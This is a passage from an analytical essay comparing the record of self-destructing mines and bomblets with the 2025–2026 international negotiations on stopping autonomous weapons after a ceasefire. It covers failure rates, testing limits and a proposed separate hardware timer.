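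Some of this fire may have come from units that had not heard the order, but some may have been deliberate. The pause and restart suggest that not all of it was already in the air when the order was given. A ballistic missile takes only around ten minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, so any that landed an hour after the order must have been launched after it. But a slow attack drone flying at 180 km/h needs about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, so one launched before the announcement could arrive hours after the shooting was supposed to have stopped.

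### Clearing what cannot be recalled

Amended Protocol II requires whoever controls a mined area after the fighting to clear the land mines or keep them fenced and guarded. A party that laid mines in an area it no longer controls must offer technical and material help to the party now in control, to the extent that party permits.

Article 9 also requires the parties to keep records of their mines and, once active hostilities end, to use those records to protect civilians. They must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General their records for areas they no longer control. But either party may withhold this information for security reasons while one side's troops are still on the other's territory.

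Good records of where weapons are can achieve much of what recalling them would. Under the Black Sea grain deal of July 2022, Ukraine guided merchant ships through safe channels in the minefields it had laid off its own ports. The war continued and the mines stayed live, but about 1,000 shiploads of grain and other food left in the year before Russia withdrew from the deal. Drifting mines remained a danger because nobody could chart where they would go.

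In the Strait of Hormuz, by contrast, Iran had no systematic record of its mines, according to US officials cited in The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines* (2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister denied in March that Iran was laying mines at all (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Clearing Strait of Hormuz of mines could take 6 months*, 2026). In August, another said that only Iran knew where the mines were, according to Kazianis's *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026).

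The legal duties were also weaker than on land, since Amended Protocol II leaves out anti-ship mines and Iran signed but never ratified the 1907 Hague convention. That left the June 2026 memorandum between Iran and the United States, which Chatham House reads as making Iran responsible for clearing the strait. The sentence it quotes is badly drafted, and leaves unclear whether Iran had 30 days to finish the work or only to begin it. Chatham House still wanted Iran involved, because Iran might know the mines' types and arming settings as well as their positions. The clearance crews also needed a lasting ceasefire, since they work slowly and predictably, which makes them easy targets.

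In April, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that fully clearing the Strait of Hormuz of mines could take six months and would probably not start until the war ended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Pentagon spokesman called the information inaccurate. Clearing the main lanes alone took about four and a half months. A maritime information centre was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes after the US military had declared them clear, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

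It has since become almost impossible to tell how dangerous the mines from the spring still are. In October, according to Hilotin's *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*, the US military rejected Iranian reports that ships were hitting mines but did not say which incidents it meant. Schuler's *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 29 November American forces destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that was trying to lay more mines. Three days later, Iran's navy said that a tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine in the eastern part of the strait (Al-Monitor, *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine in Strait*, 2026). If the navy is right about the cause, the mine may have been in the water since March, or Iran may have laid it that week.

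## Whether the record of mines applies to autonomous weapons

No treaty yet sets a deadline or a failure limit for stopping an autonomous weapon. The nearest thing is a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has negotiated for the parties to the CCW. Some of its vocabulary comes from the rules on mines. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that users can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapons carry self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms.

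Because the draft says "and/or", it does not require a weapon to have both an off command and a timer. A drone with a radio link and an off command but no timer would satisfy the draft, although jamming would stop the command from reaching it. A drone with a six-hour timer and no receiver would also satisfy it, but could go on attacking for up to six hours after a ceasefire.

The draft also recommends limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, and on the number of attacks it may carry out by itself. A limit on the number of attacks can stop a weapon without a clock or a message. A drone permitted two attacks stops attacking after the second, even if it lost its link hours earlier. A mine has such a limit because it can explode only once. But the limit does not stop a weapon that has not yet found a target, which may still be searching when a ceasefire begins.

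### The debate of September 2026

By 1 September 2026 the chair had removed the limit on the number of attacks, and the clause on stopping had become shorter. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, records delegates discussing whether users can deactivate or neutralize lethal autonomous weapons systems in a timely manner. The clause apparently no longer mentioned mechanisms that act by themselves.

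The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because the law of war sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed adapting the rule on scatterable anti-vehicle mines instead. States would take measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralize or deactivate a weapon when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which they activated it. A ceasefire would presumably end that purpose, which gives the proposal one advantage over the chair's wording, because "timely" does not refer to any event. But the proposal left out the back-up that the mine rule also requires where feasible. As with the mines, the user would decide when the purpose had ended.

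China wanted developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and pointed out that some small systems already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. The United Arab Emirates, Sri Lanka and Ecuador defended the clause. Ukraine's delegate traced parallels back to the Hague Conventions of 1907.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were obligatory. The ICRC's representative considered all of them necessary, though the details could vary, and noted that the clause required only that users be able to deactivate a weapon. Israel called the measures practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia could not support wording that required them in every case. Norway's delegate thought the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. With that wording, an engineer cannot tell whether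 a drone must have a timer.

According to United Nations transcripts, Norway called the compromise a "razor-thin landing zone" on 3 September. The group's chair later told the committee preparing the CCW's review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128. Delegates kept revising the text until the last evening, so the adopted clause may differ from the wording of 1 September.

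The text's legal status is clearer. According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate reminded the others that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

On 21 November the review conference agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, but governments left open whether they will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to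 American and Russian opposition. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) likewise describes countries that already have the technology as the reluctant ones.

The texts on autonomous weapons are much vaguer than the rules on mines:

| Rule | Failure limit | Deadline | Back-up | Binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amended Protocol II, scatterable anti-personnel mines | 10% fail to self-destruct; 1 in 1,000 still works | 30 days; 120 days | Required | Yes |
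| Amended Protocol II, scatterable anti-vehicle mines | None | End of the military purpose | Required where feasible | Yes |
| CCW draft on LAWS, December 2025 | None | "Timely" | Optional | No |
| US proposal, September 2026 | None | End of the military purpose | None | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | None | The time frame the commander intends | None | Only within the US Defense Department |

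### The American directive

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further input from the operator before continuing.

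If the link is down, the weapon can send a request but will receive no reply, so it has to stop. The directive does not specify how long the weapon may wait for a reply. It also leaves the time frame to the commander, who has to choose it without knowing when a ceasefire will begin.

Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected. The 2012 version barred such weapons on uncrewed vehicles from starting to choose their own targets when they lost communications. The rule did not restrict fully autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets even when the link works.

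The directive is stricter about testing than the CCW draft. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and engineers must check that the safety functions still work after every software change. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

### From mines to autonomous weapons

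The argument from the record of mines and bomblets has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Simple stopping mechanisms that had done well in tests failed in the field at rates of 1% or more.
2. Autonomous weapons will have to stop under conditions that are as bad or worse.
3. Good test results are therefore not enough to show that autonomous weapons will stand down.

The failure rates for Kuwait (at least 1.7% of mines) and Lebanon (about 10% of M85 bomblets at three sites) include duds that were no longer live or had never armed. A drone that ran out of power and lay in a field with its warhead intact would also count as a dud in such statistics, even though it had stopped attacking. So the record does not imply that 1% of autonomous weapons will keep attacking. For mines, the comparable figure is probably 0.2% or less.

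Standing down is also easier than self-destructing. An autonomous weapon needs power, sensors and a working computer to keep attacking, so most breakdowns end the attack, much as a flat battery disables a mine.

The ways tests misled people are more relevant than the rates. The M85's owners fired it onto hard ground, where few bomblets needed the self-destruct fuze, so thousands of firings gave little evidence about that fuze. Tests of a drone's lost-link routine can have the same problem. Testers might switch off the transmitter a hundred times without reproducing the badly timed command that apparently kept the Navy's Fire Scout flying towards Washington.

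It is unclear whether conditions for autonomous weapons will be at least as bad as they were for mines. The physical stress is often lower. A howitzer subjects a bomblet to many thousands of times the force of gravity, while soldiers launch many drones by hand or from a rail and can repair the reusable ones between flights. But a mine's timer has few parts, whereas stopping a drone may depend on its radio, its navigation and a large amount of software. The enemy is also trying to disrupt these systems, while nobody tried to disrupt the timers in Kuwait. Developers keep changing the software too, and after each update, earlier tests are good evidence only for the parts that stayed the same.

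The conclusion holds as long as field conditions differ from test conditions in ways that affect stopping, which they clearly do, even if they are not worse overall.

The CCW text may do little to close this gap. The December draft recommends testing that includes "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 2 September that changes to the wording over time should limit testing to simulations, so that battlefields do not become testing grounds. That aim is humane, but a simulation includes only the faults that somebody thought of, even if a computer runs it thousands of times overnight. A simulation of the M85, for example, would have included crimped fuzes only if a programmer had added them.

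At the same session Russia objected to wording that would require LAWS to be predictable, traceable and explainable, because it found these terms unclear. Pakistan's delegate defined a system as predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it consistently behaves that way. Both definitions are clear when applied to a stopping mechanism, because testers know when the weapon should stop and can count how often it does.

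### Rehearsals, fault reports and fuel

Testers can check a reusable drone's ability to stop every day, but they can test each mine's self-destruction only once. If 20 drones each stop correctly in all of 150 tests, that makes 3,000 trials without a failure, about as many as it takes to show a failure rate below 0.1%. Testers would have to use up 3,000 mines to show the same.

However, the drone trials are not independent, because they reuse the same 20 drones. If 5% of drones leave the factory with a bad switch, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 has one, and all 3,000 rehearsals could then succeed. Repeated trials are good at finding faults in the software that all the drones share, but they can easily miss faults in individual drones. To show that fewer than 1% have a bad switch, testers would need to test about 300 drones. They also can't rehearse an explosive self-destruct mechanism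 without losing the drone.

Unlike an American scatterable mine, which tests its circuits only once, a drone can compare two clocks throughout its flight and turn back if they disagree. It can also report the fault to its operator, but when communication is cut, this is less useful than a check that ends the attack automatically, because the report needs the link that has failed.

Fuel or battery life is a more dependable limit than rehearsals or fault reports. A small drone with half an hour of battery life cannot still be flying an hour after a ceasefire, whatever its software does. This is clear without trials. For weapons that must keep flying to attack, the record of mines therefore matters mainly during the rest of one flight. That may still be a long time, since a large drone can stay up for a day or more and a slow attack drone for many hours.

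There will probably also be fewer autonomous weapons than bomblets. A 1% failure rate would have left some 40,000 duds in Lebanon, but it would leave only 20 of 2,000 autonomous weapons still active. However, unlike duds, which stay where they fall, those 20 would search for targets, and a single hit on a warship could end a ceasefire. The number of autonomous weapons may not stay small either, since Russia and Ukraine already use small drones by the million, though people still steer most of them.

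### One program in every weapon

Mines from the same production lot can share a fault. An entire fleet of autonomous weapons can share a software fault, because every weapon runs a copy of the same program.

Suppose that each of 2,000 autonomous weapons has an independent 1% chance of not stopping. About 20 will keep attacking after a ceasefire, and the number will almost always be between 10 and 30. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a fault that prevents all of them from stopping. The average is still 20, but in 99 ceasefires out of 100 every weapon stops, and in the other one all 2,000 keep attacking. An air defence that could cope with 20 stray drones might not cope with 2,000, and the other side would have good reason to think that the war had resumed.

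A software fault of this kind caused an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to fail to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991, during the same war in which the Gator mines fell on Kuwait. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer calculated time. The error grew the longer the system ran, and after about 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected the system to run for only a few hours at a stretch, so short tests could all have passed without revealing the fault. A drone that counts down its permission in software could have a similar fault, and it might show up only on the longest missions.

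Shared software does make repairs easier. Corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after the attack, whereas nobody can repair a mine's timer once the mine is laid. But an army can't update a drone that has lost contact either.

An enemy normally wants the other side's weapons to stop, so most deliberate interference makes them more likely to stand down. But a jammer can also block a recall order, and some groups may want a ceasefire to fail, such as an armed group left out of the negotiations. Such a group might be able to hack one side's drones to keep them attacking, but it could not hack a mine that has no receiver.

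### A drone that waits

A drone that fails to deactivate can endanger people over a much larger area, and much sooner, than a mine, which endangers those who come near it, possibly for months. At 100 km/h, with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, a drone searches 50 square kilometres in an hour. Fences and maps can protect people from mines that nobody can recall, but they offer little protection against a drone that is still searching for targets.

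A drone can also combine the two dangers by landing beside a road, switching off its rotors and waiting for a vehicle. Both armies in Ukraine have used drones this way, usually with a pilot watching through the camera. If software replaced the pilot, the drone would behave much like an anti-vehicle mine that can fly to its target.

The battery then no longer limits the drone to a short operating time. Suppose the drone uses 500 watts in flight and 2 watts while it waits. A battery that lasts half an hour in the air holds 250 watt-hours. If the drone keeps a fifth of that for its attack, it can wait for 100 hours, or about four days. With a small solar panel, it could wait for months.

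Such a drone might be a mine under Amended Protocol II, because it lies on the ground until a vehicle comes near and then explodes. A lawyer could reply that the vehicle triggers the drone's take-off, not the explosion, or that no one has put the drone in place, since it lands by itself. If the drone did count as a scatterable mine and its targets were people, it would need a back-up and have to meet the 1996 limits. A similar drone that circled overhead would fall only under the non-binding text on LAWS, although it could reach many more people in the first hour after a ceasefire.

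### A clock that the mission software cannot change

Engineers can deal with several of these problems by separating the stopping mechanism from the mission software, which flies the drone and chooses its targets. If the timer is part of the same program, a frozen computer could disable the timer while leaving the weapon armed. A separate timer could work like this:

1. The launch starts a small quartz clock with its own battery.
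2. While it runs, the clock holds a switch closed in the circuit that fires the warhead.
3. When the set time is up, the clock releases the switch and a spring opens it.
4. A latch keeps the switch open, so that nothing on board can close it again.

If the clock's battery dies or its wire breaks, the switch opens as well. The mission computer has no connection to the clock, so neither a software fault nor a hacker who takes over the computer can extend the time. The main remaining dangers are a clock that runs too slowly and a switch that sticks closed. A second clock with its own switch on the same wire would reduce both, since either switch can break the circuit.

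The December draft also recommends that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. A separate clock physically enforces this for the time limit. The clock can also stay the same when the mission software changes. Engineers can then test a few simple parts thoroughly and don't have to repeat the whole test programme after every update, as long as the rest of the firing circuit stays the same too.

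Rocket engineers already test the parts of a flight-termination system, which destroys a rocket that goes off course, and calculate the reliability of the whole. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a highly reliable flight-termination system to have a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take almost 3,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical because each trial would destroy a rocket.

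On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the destruct charges went off after the rocket lost control, but the rocket took about another 40 seconds to break up. Keeping the stop system separate from the rest of the weapon can ensure that a stop command gets through, but the part that carries out the command must also be strong enough to stop the weapon.

The clock itself would probably add only a few dollars and a few tens of grams to each weapon. False stops may be a bigger drawback. If an army launches 2,000 weapons a day and the switch opens too early in 1% of them, the army loses 20 attacks every day of the war, while the switch is most valuable on the last day. The switch would also stop some stray weapons earlier in the war, but a commander will notice the lost attacks sooner.

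The user also has to choose the time limit before launch, so a commander who needs the weapon for another hour cannot extend the limit. A designer could give the clock its own receiver for signed extensions, but that would bring back some of the complexity and hacking risk that the separate clock avoids.

A drone keeps flying after its warhead's firing circuit is opened, so it may keep searching and could still ram something. Cutting power to the motors would stop it completely, but over a town the drone would fall on whatever was below. A drone that fires missiles would need a switch for each missile or for the launch circuit they share.

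### What the ICRC, campaigners and opponents of new rules want

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to keep the recommended measures and negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, a phrase that also appears in the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, this ban would apply no matter how reliably the weapons stop.

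The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It reasons that these are unlikely to be civilian when the weapon strikes, unlike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. This restriction is a sensible way to protect civilians during a war, but it would not protect a ceasefire, because a warship is still a military object after the fighting stops.

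Campaigners also want the controls to cover stopping a weapon. In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralize a system. Stop Killer Robots told the same session that users must understand how a weapon works and limit what it does. Like the ICRC, it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

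Israel considers existing law sufficient. The United States has rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Pakistan's delegate identified the weakness in relying on care, which is a standard of conduct and not the capacity to act. A commander who took every reasonable care would meet the standard but still could not stop a weapon that has neither a working link nor a timer.

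The American delegation argued that neutralizing a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes infeasible. Singapore's delegate pointed out that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene. Finland's delegate noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

These are good reasons not to require that a person be able to intervene at every moment, but much weaker reasons to do without a timer, which needs no intervention. The Pentagon's interim policy requires every American mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up. If that is feasible for a mine, a timer should also be feasible for a drone that costs many times more.

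States could directly require a separate timer. Inspectors could check for one by opening a drone and tracing the wire from the clock to the detonator, which is much easier than measuring a failure rate. Neither the December draft nor the American proposal requires a separate timer.
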